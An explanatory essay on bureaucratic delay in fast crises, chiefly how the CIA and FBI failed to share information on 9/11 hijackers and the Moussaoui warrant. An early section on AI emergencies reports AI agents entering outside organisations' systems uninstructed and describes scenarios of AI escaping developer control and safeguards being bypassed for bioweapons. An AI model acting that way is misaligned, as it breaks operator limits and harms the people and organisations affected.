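# Bureaucratic Delay in Fast-Moving Crises: September 11, Hurricane Katrina, Early COVID-19 Testing and the Prospect of an AI Emergency

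## How an emergency response works and where time is lost

Bureaucratic delay in an emergency is time that a government loses because of how it organises itself, including which office may know what, who must approve a step, and who has to ask whom for help. Flooded roads, hidden attackers and a virus that spreads before its carriers feel ill also slow a response, but bureaucratic delay arises within institutions, where people could in principle have acted sooner.

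Bureaucratic delay is unusually well documented in three American crises. On September 11, 2001, nineteen terrorists hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people, although intelligence officers had already picked up traces of some of the hijackers. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans, and many residents waited days for help. In early 2020, the United States went weeks without enough working tests for COVID-19. A fourth case, from Australia in 2026, involves an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little human supervision) and a warning that took days to reach the top of government.

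### Who does what

Nine bodies recur in the American events and in plans for future ones. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects and analyses intelligence about foreign countries and groups, and has no police powers inside the United States. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes and pursues spies and terrorists inside the United States. Both belong to the Intelligence Community, which had 14 agencies according to *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2006).

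The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control. In 2001 it was also responsible for aviation security. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) defends the continent's airspace. The United States and Canada set it up in 1958 to guard against Soviet bombers.

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 in response to the September 11 attacks, bringing border, transport and disaster agencies under one secretary. One of these, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), coordinates federal aid after disasters. It normally sends help only after a lower level of government formally asks for it, an arrangement called request-driven response. The department also includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks and advises the companies that run power,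 water and other essential services.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks and develops laboratory tests for new diseases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices, including diagnostic tests, can be sold.

### What the slow steps protect

Incompetence sometimes explains a late response, but most of the steps that slow a response in a crisis are useful on ordinary days. Nobody can judge how much harm a delay did without knowing what the step was for.

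No single controller can watch a whole country's air traffic, so in 2001 the FAA spread much of the work over 22 regional control centres. A national command centre in Herndon, Virginia, managed the daily flow, and a headquarters in Washington sat above them. This division of labour let each controller concentrate on keeping the aircraft in one area apart. But as the 9/11 Commission's report (2004) pointed out, it also meant that each centre had only part of the information, so controllers in Boston could know something that their colleagues in New York, Cleveland, Herndon and Washington did not.

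The division between the CIA and the FBI is meant to keep an agency that works in secret abroad from policing people at home. Such a division can become an information barrier, meaning a legal, security or customary rule, or a mistaken belief about one, that stops one office from telling another what it knows. Mistaken beliefs matter as much as actual rules, because an official who wrongly thinks the law forbids a phone call won't make it.

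Standing procedures mostly protect accuracy. Before 2001, airliners occasionally strayed slightly off course or briefly lost radio contact, almost always for mundane reasons. Controllers therefore called the aircraft, then its airline, then other planes nearby before anyone raised an alarm, which could take five minutes or more, according to the 9/11 Commission. This is confirmation before escalation, the practice of verifying a report before passing it upward. It reduces the number of false alarms that reach senior people and protects the public from their possible consequences, such as fighter jets in crowded airspace or the arrest of an innocent person.

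Approvals protect legality and accountability, but they can involve many people, as the hijacking protocol of 2001 shows. The pilot would report the hijacking by radio or by setting the aircraft's transponder (the device that broadcasts its identity and altitude) to the code 7500. The controller would tell a supervisor, who would inform managers up to FAA headquarters. A hijack coordinator there would ask the Pentagon's National Military Command Center for a fighter escort. Officers at the command center would seek approval from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Once the office approved, an order would go down NORAD's chain of command to a base with aircraft on alert. The escort would follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it. Only the president or the secretary of defense could order an airliner shot down.

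Every link in that chain has a good justification. Few people would want a regional traffic manager to be able to order a passenger plane shot down, and the protocol kept that decision with officials who answer to voters or to Congress. The Commission noted that the planners assumed there would be time for the request to pass through both agencies. There usually would be time in the kind of hijacking they had in mind, where the hijackers want to land and bargain.

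Search warrants work in a similar way. In terrorism and espionage cases, FBI agents could apply for them under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a 1978 law on secret searches and wiretaps aimed at foreign powers and their agents. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General traced the steps an application went through before September 11. Agents in a field office wrote up the investigation, supervisors and specialists at FBI headquarters worked on it, lawyers in two separate offices reviewed it, and a special court ruled on it. Urgent cases could take an expedited route. The lawyers were cautious partly because errors in earlier applications had worried the court enough for it to impose new requirements.

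A slow step may be a safeguard working as intended, or one better suited to slower events. Some delays protect nothing, such as when a memo sits unread or a caller dials a base that closed years ago.

### Five kinds of lag

Splitting the time between an event and an effective response into five lags helps show what needs fixing. A government that notices a danger late needs better sensors or spies, but those will not help one that notices early and then argues over who may sign the order. The names of the lags are working terms for comparing crises, not official doctrine.

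Suppose, to take an invented example, that a toxic chemical starts leaking into a city's drinking water at midnight.

| Lag | What it measures | In the example | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | Time from an event to the moment anyone in a responsible organisation notices it | A technician at the waterworks sees an odd reading at 3 a.m. | 3 |
| Recognition lag | Time from noticing an event to understanding that it is an emergency | She suspects the sensor, tests a second sample, and at 5 a.m. knows that the water is unsafe | 2 |
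| Escalation lag | Time from that understanding to the moment it reaches someone with power to act | The night manager does not pick up; the health commissioner hears at 6 a.m. | 1 |
| Authorisation lag | Time from reaching that person to a decision or legal permission | The commissioner waits for a lawyer's opinion and orders the supply shut at 10 a.m. | 4 |
| Delivery lag | Time from the decision to an effect on the ground | Crews close the last valve at 4 p.m. | 6 |

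The whole response takes 16 hours. A better sensor could save at most three of them. A standing order that let the technician shut off the supply herself would save up to five, the hours spent on escalation and authorisation, but if she were wrong it would needlessly cut off a city's water. More crews would shorten only the last stage.

Real events are less orderly than this. Agencies move at different speeds, so one may have recognised an emergency that another has not yet detected. Lags can also overlap, because an official may act first and get permission afterwards. Recognition is the hardest of the five to put a time on. Phone calls are logged, but there is usually no record of the moment when somebody understands what a report means, so historians have to infer it from what that person did next.

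### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what the public knows about these delays comes from official inquiries, and the type of inquiry affects what investigators could see.

An independent commission has the widest reach. Congress and the president created the 9/11 Commission by law in November 2002, with five Republicans and five Democrats. It reviewed more than 2.5 million pages of documents, interviewed over 1,200 people in ten countries, including nearly every relevant senior official from two administrations, and heard public testimony from 160 witnesses. Its stated aim was to explain the events, not to blame individuals. The commissioners conceded that they had not interviewed every knowledgeable person or found every relevant document.

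Congressional committees also investigate crises. In February 2002, the Senate and House intelligence committees agreed to hold a Joint Inquiry into what the intelligence agencies had known before the September 11 attacks. It was the first time that permanent committees of both chambers had combined in a single investigation. After Katrina, each chamber produced its own report. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), published in February by the House's Select Bipartisan Committee, examined the preparations and response of local, state and federal government. The Senate's report, Collins and Lieberman's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), followed in May. Its 737 pages drew on eight months of work, including formal interviews with more than 325 people, about 838,000 pages of documents and 22 public hearings.

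Committees depend on the cooperation of the people they investigate, and the senators investigating Katrina published separate statements on how much they had received. *Additional Views*, by Collins, Stevens and colleagues, described the investigation as the most comprehensive of the Katrina reviews. The additional views in *Hurricane Katrina* also include a complaint that the White House failed to cooperate and so kept the committee from assessing a key part of the federal government's role. The Senate record is therefore likely to be weaker on the White House than on the agencies below it.

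An inspector general is a watchdog inside a department whose staff investigate its employees. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General investigated the FBI's conduct before September 11 at the request of the FBI's director. Its team of nine conducted 225 interviews and read over 14,000 pages. Unlike the 9/11 Commission, it judged the performance of individual employees. The investigators also interviewed CIA staff and obtained CIA documents, but they acknowledged having less access there than inside their own department. This was a handicap because the dispute was over what one agency had told the other. The full 2004 report is classified Top Secret. A redacted version (Office of the Inspector General, 2005) came out a year later without the chapter on a suspect who was still on trial, and the unclassified text with that chapter followed in June 2006.

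Congress did not create an equivalent of the 9/11 Commission for COVID-19 testing, so more of the record on testing comes from inspectors general and the agencies' reviews of their own work.

All these investigators had the benefit of hindsight. The 9/11 Commission warned its readers about this by quoting Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of Pearl Harbor, who found it "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals". It added that later events colour people's memories. A taped call or a logged message is therefore better evidence of when a delay occurred than an official's recollection two years later.

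### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is a sudden event in which an AI system's actions, or its misuse, threaten serious harm and require the government to act within hours or days. This definition excludes slower harms, such as job losses from automation, even if they turn out to be severe.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three hypothetical AI emergencies: a powerful system escapes its developer's control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or users bypass a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons. The first scenario includes an escalation lag, because some of the company's employees see the danger coming but do not know whom in government to contact or whether anyone there would take them seriously.

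In October 2026, CISA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The guidance defines an "SI control incident", or more plainly an AI control incident, as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. SI stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order requires agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

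"Uninstructed" excludes cases in which a hacker tricks the agent into misbehaving. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system and may involve an unauthorised payment, a misused machine or a break-in. Control incidents and emergencies only partly overlap. An agent that breaks its limits inside a sealed test causes a control incident but probably not an emergency, while a terrorist using a willing chatbot could cause an emergency without any loss of control.

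In 2024 all this existed only in scenarios. It became a practical problem in 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their own agents had got into outside organisations' systems without being instructed to. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended a NIST workshop on handling AI incidents in May, and the agency published the findings in November (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). Participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If they are right, even an air traffic controller's five-minute routine could take too long.

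Several of the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend would shorten these lags. Monitoring for unexpected activity reduces detection lag, and severity criteria that a company agrees in advance reduce recognition lag. A policy that sets the response to defined scenarios beforehand, with software to enforce it, could settle most of the authorisation before a crisis. But the practices are voluntary and aimed mainly at the organisations that train and test the agents. Notifying the government is the ninth of the ten. It is also unsettled who should do what once an incident spreads beyond one company. In November, NIST still listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

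## The two hijackers the CIA had identified, January 2000 to September 2001

Al Qaeda members Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were two of the five men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77 and crashed it into the Pentagon. The CIA knew by early January 2000 that Mihdhar had a visa for the United States, and by March that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI, whose job was to find terrorists inside the country, learned both facts in late August 2001.

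The most detailed account is *Two September 11 Hijackers*, a chapter of the review by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The investigators identified five occasions when the FBI learned something about the two men or could have. They used pseudonyms, such as Dwight and Donna, for most of the officers involved. They found no evidence that anyone in the Intelligence Community had specific intelligence about the September 11 plot. The failure was that the CIA knew about two suspected terrorists and did not tell the FBI, which could have looked for them.

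### The draft that never went out

In late 1999 the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, analysed messages linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The messages suggested that part of an "operational cadre" would travel to Kuala Lumpur in early January, and mentioned the names Nawaf, Khalid and Salem. The NSA sent its reports to both the CIA and the FBI. Its database held enough information to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al-Hazmi, but nobody asked the agency to search it.

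Intelligence officers were already on high alert for attacks around the new millennium. Michelle, a desk officer in the CIA's Bin Laden Unit, linked the travellers to al Qaeda and to the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, which had killed over 200 people. The CIA worked out that "Khalid" was Khalid al-Mihdhar. He reached Kuala Lumpur on January 5, and CIA headquarters obtained a photocopy of his Saudi passport. It contained a multiple-entry US visa, and he had listed New York as his destination on the application.

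Dwight, an FBI agent on loan to the Bin Laden Unit, opened the cables (the CIA's internal messages) about the visa within hours. At about 9:30 one morning he began drafting a Central Intelligence Report (CIR), the form the CIA used to pass information to particular agencies. He addressed it to FBI headquarters and the bureau's New York office, and included the visa details. FBI staff on loan could draft such reports, but only supervisors could release them. At about 4 p.m. Michelle added the note "pls hold off on CIR for now". She attributed the instruction to John, the unit's CIA deputy chief. In mid-January Dwight e-mailed John to ask whether the report was "a no go" or he should rewrite it. The CIA could find no reply, and the report never went out.

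Nobody has explained why the draft was not sent. Dwight, Michelle and John told the investigators that they did not remember it. The unit regularly sent such reports, more than 1,000 of them between July 1999 and September 10, 2001, mostly to the FBI. The inspector general's staff discovered the draft only in February 2004, when they noticed its title on a list of CIA documents that FBI employees had opened.

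The CIA's claim that it did tell the FBI about the visa rests mainly on another cable. About three hours after adding her note, Michelle wrote to several CIA stations that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone "to the FBI for further investigation". She did not name the sender or recipient. She later told the investigators that somebody else must have told her this, but she could not remember who. The investigators found no trace of the documents in FBI files and no witness who remembered handing them over. *Two September 11 Hijackers* therefore treats the cable as uncorroborated, which seems right, although the investigators could not search the CIA's databases themselves.

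The FBI received part of the story. On the night of January 5 and again the next morning, a CIA officer on loan to FBI headquarters briefed two supervisors there about Mihdhar's trip. He then wrote an e-mail listing what he had told them, in case the FBI later complained that he had left something out. The list does not include the visa. Both supervisors said they would have recognised its importance at once. The rest of his information went into a briefing paper for the FBI's director, which agents elsewhere could not search, and nobody followed it up after the millennium alert ended.

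On January 8 Mihdhar, Hazmi and a third man flew to Bangkok, where the CIA lost track of them. In early March CIA officers in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown on to Los Angeles on January 15. The next day one office wrote to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center that it had read the report "with interest". Nobody told the FBI or put Hazmi on a watchlist, which would have alerted visa and border officials to his name. Mihdhar had been on the same plane to Los Angeles, but nobody in the Intelligence Community discovered this until August 2001.

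### San Diego and the *Cole* bombing

The two men made little effort to hide. They moved to San Diego in February 2000, where Omar al-Bayoumi, a Saudi whom the FBI had briefly investigated, helped them rent an apartment. They opened bank accounts, obtained driving licences and took flying lessons under their own names, and Hazmi was listed in the telephone directory. In May they became lodgers in the home of an FBI informant. He mentioned two young Saudis called Nawaf and Khalid to his FBI handler, who did not obtain their surnames.

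No FBI policy required the handler to ask. The San Diego field office also ranked counterterrorism fourth among its priorities, behind drugs, white-collar crime and violent crime, although headquarters had made it a top priority in 1998. Even so, a searchable record of the two names could have given agents in New York somewhere to start in August 2001. Mihdhar left the country on June 10, 2000. Hazmi moved to Arizona in December and to New Jersey in April 2001.

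In October 2000, two suicide bombers in a boat attacked the USS *Cole*, an American destroyer, in Yemen and killed 17 sailors. The FBI's New York office led the investigation and wanted to find the suspected organiser, a man known as Khallad. In early January 2001, a CIA officer showed surveillance photographs from the Kuala Lumpur meeting to an informant the CIA shared with the FBI. The informant was "ninety percent" certain that one of them showed Khallad. The man was actually Hazmi, but Khallad had also been at the meeting, so the mistaken identification pointed to a real link between Mihdhar and the *Cole* bombing.

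The identification did not reach the FBI. The bureau's representative spoke none of the informant's languages, so he relied on the summaries that the CIA wrote for other agencies. He believed these were complete, but CIA staff edited them down from internal cables, and the identification appeared only in a cable.

Cofer Black, who had run the Counterterrorist Center, disputed this account. He told Congress in 2002 that the FBI had had access to the information "from the beginning". The investigators had good reasons to disagree. The FBI representative wrote a 34-page report on the informant's statements that January and did not mention the identification. The previous December, the informant had recognised Khallad in a different photograph, and the CIA officer had recorded that he had the informant repeat the identification for the FBI representative. The officer's January cable contains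 no such note.

### The meeting in New York

In May 2001 John, by then on loan to FBI headquarters, began to worry about an attack in Southeast Asia and reopened the March 2000 cable on Hazmi's flight. He gave three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to Donna, an FBI analyst working on the *Cole* case, who wrote Mihdhar's name on the back of one. According to Donna, nobody told her about the visa, the flight or Khallad. John did not remember the conversation, but he told the investigators that he would not have mentioned Khallad because he had not yet confirmed the identification. Waiting for confirmation before escalating kept the FBI from learning the fact that would have interested it most.

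On June 11 Donna took the photographs to a meeting with the *Cole* investigators in New York. Two people came from the CIA: an analyst who later said he had no authority to share the agency's information, and Mary, an FBI analyst on loan to the Bin Laden Unit. Mary's managers had asked her to read up on the Malaysia meeting in her spare time. The New York meeting had no agenda, and each side seems to have expected to learn from the other.

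Scott, one of the FBI agents on the criminal case, remembered that when he asked about Mihdhar, Donna told him "the wall" prevented her from answering. He said the meeting turned into an argument. Donna, Mary and the CIA analyst did not remember such an argument. Donna said she did not know the answers, and that the heated exchanges came after the others had left. The investigators thought this was mostly true, and blamed her for not asking the CIA more questions beforehand.

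Donna did withhold the NSA reports she had found linking Mihdhar to the suspected terrorist facility, because she believed she needed the NSA's permission to show them to criminal investigators. The NSA had sent the same reports to the New York office 18 months earlier. She asked for permission on August 27, eleven weeks after the meeting.

The danger grew in the meantime. On June 12, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, a CIA report mentioned that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, a senior al Qaeda figure, was recruiting people to join colleagues already in the United States. Mihdhar flew back into New York on July 4. On July 13 John found the cable about Khallad and asked CIA managers whether they could send the information to the FBI, which they did on August 30.

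### How the wall grew

The wall was the separation between intelligence and criminal investigations. It grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), whose special court can approve searches and wiretaps without the evidence of a crime that an ordinary warrant requires. Justice Department lawyers feared that judges would object if prosecutors used these powers to build criminal cases.

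In July 1995, Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for contacts between the FBI and the Justice Department's Criminal Division. The FBI had to notify the division when an intelligence investigation turned up facts that reasonably indicated a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could then advise agents on how to keep a prosecution possible, but they could not direct or control the investigation, or appear to do so. The procedures did not forbid FBI agents to talk to one another.

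*Two September 11 Hijackers* traces how the FBI's intelligence and criminal agents came to be almost completely separate by the summer of 2001. In late 1999 the FISA Court began to screen what passed from al Qaeda intelligence cases to criminal agents. An intelligence agent had to send the material to the FBI's national security lawyers, who sent it to a Justice Department office, which sent it to the court. In the autumn of 2000 the court learned of errors in about 100 FISA applications. Many of the errors concerned how the FBI was keeping its investigations apart. The court responded by requiring everyone at the FBI who received FISA material to sign a statement acknowledging that they needed the court's approval to pass it on.

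The court excused NSA staff from signing, on condition that the agency labelled any report that drew on FISA material. Checking each report would have slowed the NSA down, so it put a warning on all its counterterrorism reports. The FBI then had to consult the NSA's lawyers before showing any of them to a criminal investigator, even if the report had nothing to do with FISA. According to the NSA, an answer took one to five working days on average.

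FBI staff also feared for their careers, since the court had barred one agent from appearing before it and the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility had begun to investigate him. Headquarters became wary of letting agents who worked on criminal cases near any intelligence case. Many staff mistakenly came to believe that a rule about surveillance material also restricted which people could work on a case, and this belief added to the legal barrier to sharing information.

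### The routine search

On August 21, 2001, Mary found the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. She checked with a customs official working at the CIA and learned that Mihdhar had entered the country on July 4 and that there was no record of his leaving. She left Donna a message the same day, and they met on August 22. At Mary's request, a colleague asked other government agencies to watchlist the travellers, and the State Department did so on August 24. But Hazmi and Mihdhar were already in the country, so a border watchlist could do little to find them.

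Donna telephoned the New York office on August 23 to say a request was coming, which was unusual for her. Yet she marked the draft request she sent on August 28 "routine", the lowest of three levels of urgency. She told the investigators that it was "no bigger" than any other intelligence case. She wanted to find Mihdhar because of his possible link to the *Cole* and because he might leave the country at any time. She did not suspect he was about to take part in an attack.

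A supervisor forwarded the request to the squad, including Scott. Donna asked Scott to delete it because it contained NSA information. Scott argued that the search belonged in the *Cole* criminal case, because he could then assign more agents and use grand jury subpoenas, which were quicker than the tools in an intelligence case. Whether a case was labeled criminal or intelligence mattered a great deal in New York, where only one agent on the Bin Laden squad worked full time on intelligence between October 2000 and June 2001. He described himself as the squad's "leper".

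Donna and her supervisor consulted a lawyer at headquarters. By Donna's account, the lawyer agreed that this was an intelligence case and that no criminal investigator could be present if the FBI found and interviewed Mihdhar. The lawyer did not remember giving this advice. When Donna passed the advice on to Scott, he wrote back on August 29 that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand why the FBI had held back. Donna replied that headquarters was frustrated too, but "These are the rules".

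The investigators concluded that Scott had read the law correctly and that nothing in it prevented a criminal agent from attending the interview. But they thought headquarters was acting on its experience with the FISA Court and the Justice Department, which had enforced the separation strictly. Similar caution affected the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, whom agents in Minnesota had arrested earlier that month.

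Two further details make the refusal look even less necessary. The NSA said that it had approved Donna's request to share its information by August 28, yet the next morning she was still telling New York that criminal investigators could not see the document. Mihdhar had also falsely stated on his latest visa application that he had never been to the United States. That was itself a crime, and the evidence came from the State Department, so the NSA's restrictions did not apply to it. Donna received the form on August 29 and sent it to New York the next day, but nobody noticed the false statement.

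The New York office gave the search to Richard, who had never handled an intelligence case before. He spent the Labor Day weekend on another urgent matter and started on September 4. He asked the immigration service to look out for Mihdhar, but described him as a potential witness and did not tick the box for terrorism. He ordered checks of criminal, credit and vehicle records, and called Marriott hotels, because Mihdhar had given "Marriott" as his address on arrival. He also searched a commercial database and found nothing, although the FBI later found records of Hazmi in it. On September 10 he drafted a request, sent on September 11, for the Los Angeles office to check hotel and airline records.

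The investigators did not blame Richard. The terrorism task force in New York had more than 300 members, and he could have had help from experienced colleagues without involving anyone on the *Cole* case.

### Many readers and no owner

The CIA's inspector general found that 50 to 60 people had read at least one cable about the two men, and that the agency had "no coherent, functioning watch-listing program", according to CBS News. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) also recommended that an outside board review the performance of individual officers. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *CIA Director Releases IG Report on Agency 9/11 Performance* (2007) notes that the reviewers found no evidence of misconduct.

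Many people could know something and do nothing because of how CIA cables were handled. A cable went to the offices its sender expected to act, but many other people could open it without becoming responsible for acting on it. FBI staff on loan to the Bin Laden Unit explained that they often skimmed cables to see whether they had to do anything. Mary said she had no reason to deal with the Malaysia meeting in January 2000 because it was Michelle's assignment.

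Each agency also thought the other was watching for information the FBI needed. Some CIA employees assumed that the FBI staff working alongside them would pick it out, and one said the CIA was not going to "spoon feed" the bureau. The FBI staff insisted this was not their job, and no written agreement defined their duties. The most senior FBI employee in the unit left in January 2000, and the post stayed empty until July.

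The files also contained false reassurance. Anyone who saw Dwight's draft could assume a report was on its way, and anyone who read Michelle's cable would conclude that the FBI already had the documents. Mary read that cable in July 2001, on the same day she first found a reference to the visa. One named officer with a duty to confirm that the FBI had received the information might have solved this problem, whereas more readers would not have.

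The White House could not make up for the gap either, because Richard Clarke, its counterterrorism coordinator, had no access to reports that the CIA, FBI and NSA kept internal. President George W. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that his advisers would have acted if they had learned of a cell in the United States.

CIA officers contested the inspector general's findings. In the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report*, they complained that they were first given only ten days to answer a review that had taken years, and wrote that almost every charge they had been able to check had "serious problems". George Tenet, the CIA's director until 2004, called the inspector general "flat wrong" to say that he had lacked a plan against al Qaeda, according to HeraldNet's *9/11 inquiry finds fault with CIA*. His objection concerns the agency's strategy and does not explain why nobody passed on the cables.

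### Whether an earlier search would have stopped the plot

By late August 2001, the chances of stopping the attacks were probably poor. The FBI had 20 days between learning that Mihdhar was in the country and the attacks, and the investigators judged that it was not close to finding either man. A larger team might have done better, since both men had lived under their own names, and Mihdhar's false visa application would have justified arresting him. But he might have told his interrogators nothing, and the other hijackers might have gone ahead without him.

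Acting on the information in 2000 could have made more difference. If the CIA had watchlisted Mihdhar as soon as it knew of his visa, border officers could have stopped him in Los Angeles ten days later, though Al Qaeda would still have had 20 months to replace him. Surveillance might have achieved more than turning him away. Hazmi later lived in Arizona with Hani Hanjour, another hijacker, and moved with him to New Jersey, so an FBI team following Hazmi could have found Hanjour too. Several steps would have had to go right, and the inspector general declined to guess what would have happened.

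### Where the time went

The table follows the information about Hazmi's arrival.

| Lag | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Hazmi lands in Los Angeles, January 15, 2000 | CIA officers in Bangkok report his flight, early March 2000 | About 7 weeks |
| Recognition | The Bangkok report, early March 2000 | Mary grasps its importance, August 21, 2001 | More than 17 months |
| Escalation | Mary's discovery, August 21, 2001 | Donna telephones the New York office, August 23 | 2 days |
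| Authorisation | Donna's call, August 23 | New York opens the investigation, August 29 | 6 days |
| Delivery | The investigation opens, August 29 | Neither man found by September 11 | 13 days, unfinished |

The delay in sharing the information about Mihdhar's visa, by contrast, included little recognition lag, because Dwight saw within hours that the FBI needed it. Almost all of the delay was escalation lag, which lasted more than 19 months, from his draft in early January 2000 until Mary met Donna on August 22, 2001.

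## The Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui warrant, July to September 2001

In the summer of 2001, FBI agents in Phoenix and Minneapolis separately noticed that suspected Islamist extremists were taking aviation training. Their reports went to the same small unit at headquarters. Nobody found the time to test the Phoenix agent's theory, as he had wanted. When the Minneapolis agents wanted to search one man's laptop and papers, headquarters would not ask a judge for a warrant.

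### A theory about aviation students

In a memo dated July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, a counterterrorism agent in Phoenix, reported that an "inordinate number" of people of interest to the FBI were studying aviation in Arizona. He suspected that Osama bin Laden was sending students to American colleges so that they could later attack civil aviation. He proposed that headquarters compile a list of civil aviation schools and that field offices establish contact with those in their areas. He also wanted headquarters to ask other intelligence agencies for anything that supported his suspicion, and to seek authority to obtain visa information on foreigners coming to study at such schools.

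Williams was worried about a bomb on an airliner, according to the 9/11 Commission, and was not predicting suicide pilots. Most of the students he described were learning engineering or maintenance. He had no specific plot to report, so he marked the memo "routine" and expected to wait at least a couple of months for an answer.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General traced the memo through the FBI's case system in the redacted 2005 version of its review. The Phoenix office did not upload the memo until July 27. Williams had marked it for the attention of eight people, including the heads of two units at FBI headquarters: the Bin Laden Unit, which was separate from the CIA's, and the Radical Fundamentalist Unit, which handled extremist cases that belonged to no other unit. But the system did not alert the people on this list. It showed a new task, or "lead", only to the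 person assigned to it, and everyone else had to search for their own names.

On July 30 an administrative assistant assigned the lead to Ellen, an analyst in the Radical Fundamentalist Unit. (Her name, like most of the first names here, is a pseudonym.) She thought it belonged to the Bin Laden Unit and asked Jane, an analyst there, to take it, which Jane agreed to do about a week later. Ellen's unit chief, Don, wanted leads closed promptly, so on August 7 she closed this one with a note that they would "reconvene on this issue". Anyone checking the system would have thought the work was finished, but Jane had written a to-do list on a sticky note and did not get back to it before September 11.

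Few people had read the memo by then, and Don, the first name on Williams's list, had not. Jane had described it to her acting unit chief, who agreed that she should do some research first. She had also e-mailed it to an analyst in another field office, who read it and did not reply. In New York, an agent on the bin Laden squad thought the theory was wrong but did not tell Williams. Robin, another analyst in Don's unit, printed a copy on August 22 while working on the Minneapolis case, but later could not remember reading it at the time.

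Ellen and Jane had reasons for caution. Middle Eastern men had long trained at American flight schools, which were cheaper and better than most, and Williams's proposals raised the question of racial profiling. Jane was also handling threats of imminent attacks and dozens of leads a day from the *Cole* bombing. The inspector general accepted that neither woman had broken any rule, and mainly blamed a system that let analysts postpone work without a supervisor's knowledge. The FBI had also lacked a strategic analyst on bin Laden since early July.

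Even so, the investigators thought Jane should have sent the memo to the FBI's analysis division and to other agencies. She put confirmation before escalation by doing research first, which made little sense because Williams had wanted other agencies to help confirm his theory. The Commission doubted that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought it might have made the FBI take the Minneapolis case more seriously.

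### The arrest in Minneapolis

On August 15 a manager at a flight school near Minneapolis telephoned the FBI about Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen. Moussaoui had no pilot's licence but had paid over $8,000 in cash to train on a Boeing 747 simulator, and he said he only wanted to learn to take off and land. The FBI wanted to stop his training, so immigration officers arrested him the next day for overstaying his permitted visit. When he refused to let agents search his laptop and other belongings, the agents kept the items in storage.

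The case agent, Harry Samit, recognised the threat in about a day. He told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, which refers to him as "Henry", that after interviewing Moussaoui's travelling companion that evening he was certain Moussaoui meant to use an aircraft for destruction. Almost all the remaining time was spent seeking authorisation.

### Two kinds of warrant

To get a criminal search warrant, the FBI needed probable cause, which means a fair probability, far short of proof, that it would find evidence of a crime.

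A warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) required probable cause that Moussaoui was an "agent of a foreign power". The act's definition of a foreign power included governments and groups engaged in international terrorism or preparing for it. A foreigner could be an agent of such a group by belonging to it or by taking part in terrorism on its behalf. In 2001, the act did not cover a terrorist who acted alone.

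Which warrant the agents sought first also mattered. If a judge or prosecutor turned down a criminal warrant, the FISA Court might suspect the FBI of using intelligence law to get around the refusal. FBI staff called this the "smell test".

On the evening of the arrest, Samit's acting supervisor, Gary, outlined the case to the federal prosecutor on duty. The prosecutor later said he had thought there was enough for a criminal warrant and would have sought one that night, but Gary told him there was no hurry. When a second prosecutor followed up, Samit said he could not discuss an intelligence case without permission from headquarters and the Justice Department. In a 26-page report on the investigation, he had asked headquarters to obtain that permission.

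The case reached Don's unit on August 20. By Samit's account, Don told him a day or so later not to open a criminal case. Don said he had only warned that a failed application for a criminal warrant would ruin an application for a FISA warrant, and had told the agents to consult their own lawyer. That lawyer, Coleen Rowley, thought there was a "decent chance" that a judge would sign a criminal warrant. But she believed the local prosecutors often demanded more than the law required, so she advised trying FISA first.

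### The search for a foreign power

On August 22 the French authorities reported that Moussaoui had recruited a friend to fight in Chechnya, where the friend had worked for a rebel leader called Ibn Khattab. Martin, the headquarters supervisor on the case, told Gary this was not enough because Minneapolis needed a "recognized" foreign power, meaning one that the government had already named in an application to the FISA Court. The act did not require this. Martin conceded that the FBI might be able to show that Khattab's rebels were a terrorist group, but not quickly enough. Immigration officials had told Gary that they could hold Moussaoui for only seven to ten days before deporting him.

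Samit then tried to link Khattab to al Qaeda. A CIA employee told him that Khattab was "a close buddy" of bin Laden from their earlier fighting days. Samit wrote a formal request for a FISA warrant, dated August 24 and marked "immediate" (Samit, 2001). That day Martin told Gary that the case was not an emergency because there was no sign of an imminent attack, and that an ordinary application could take months.

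On August 27 Gary and Martin argued about the request. According to Gary's notes, Martin complained that it was written to get people "spun up", and Gary answered that he wanted to stop Moussaoui from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. Martin said he first heard that remark in October. Later that day Gary asked what anyone was doing about the loophole for suspects with no known group. According to his notes, Don replied, "That isn't something for you to worry about", but Don denied saying it.

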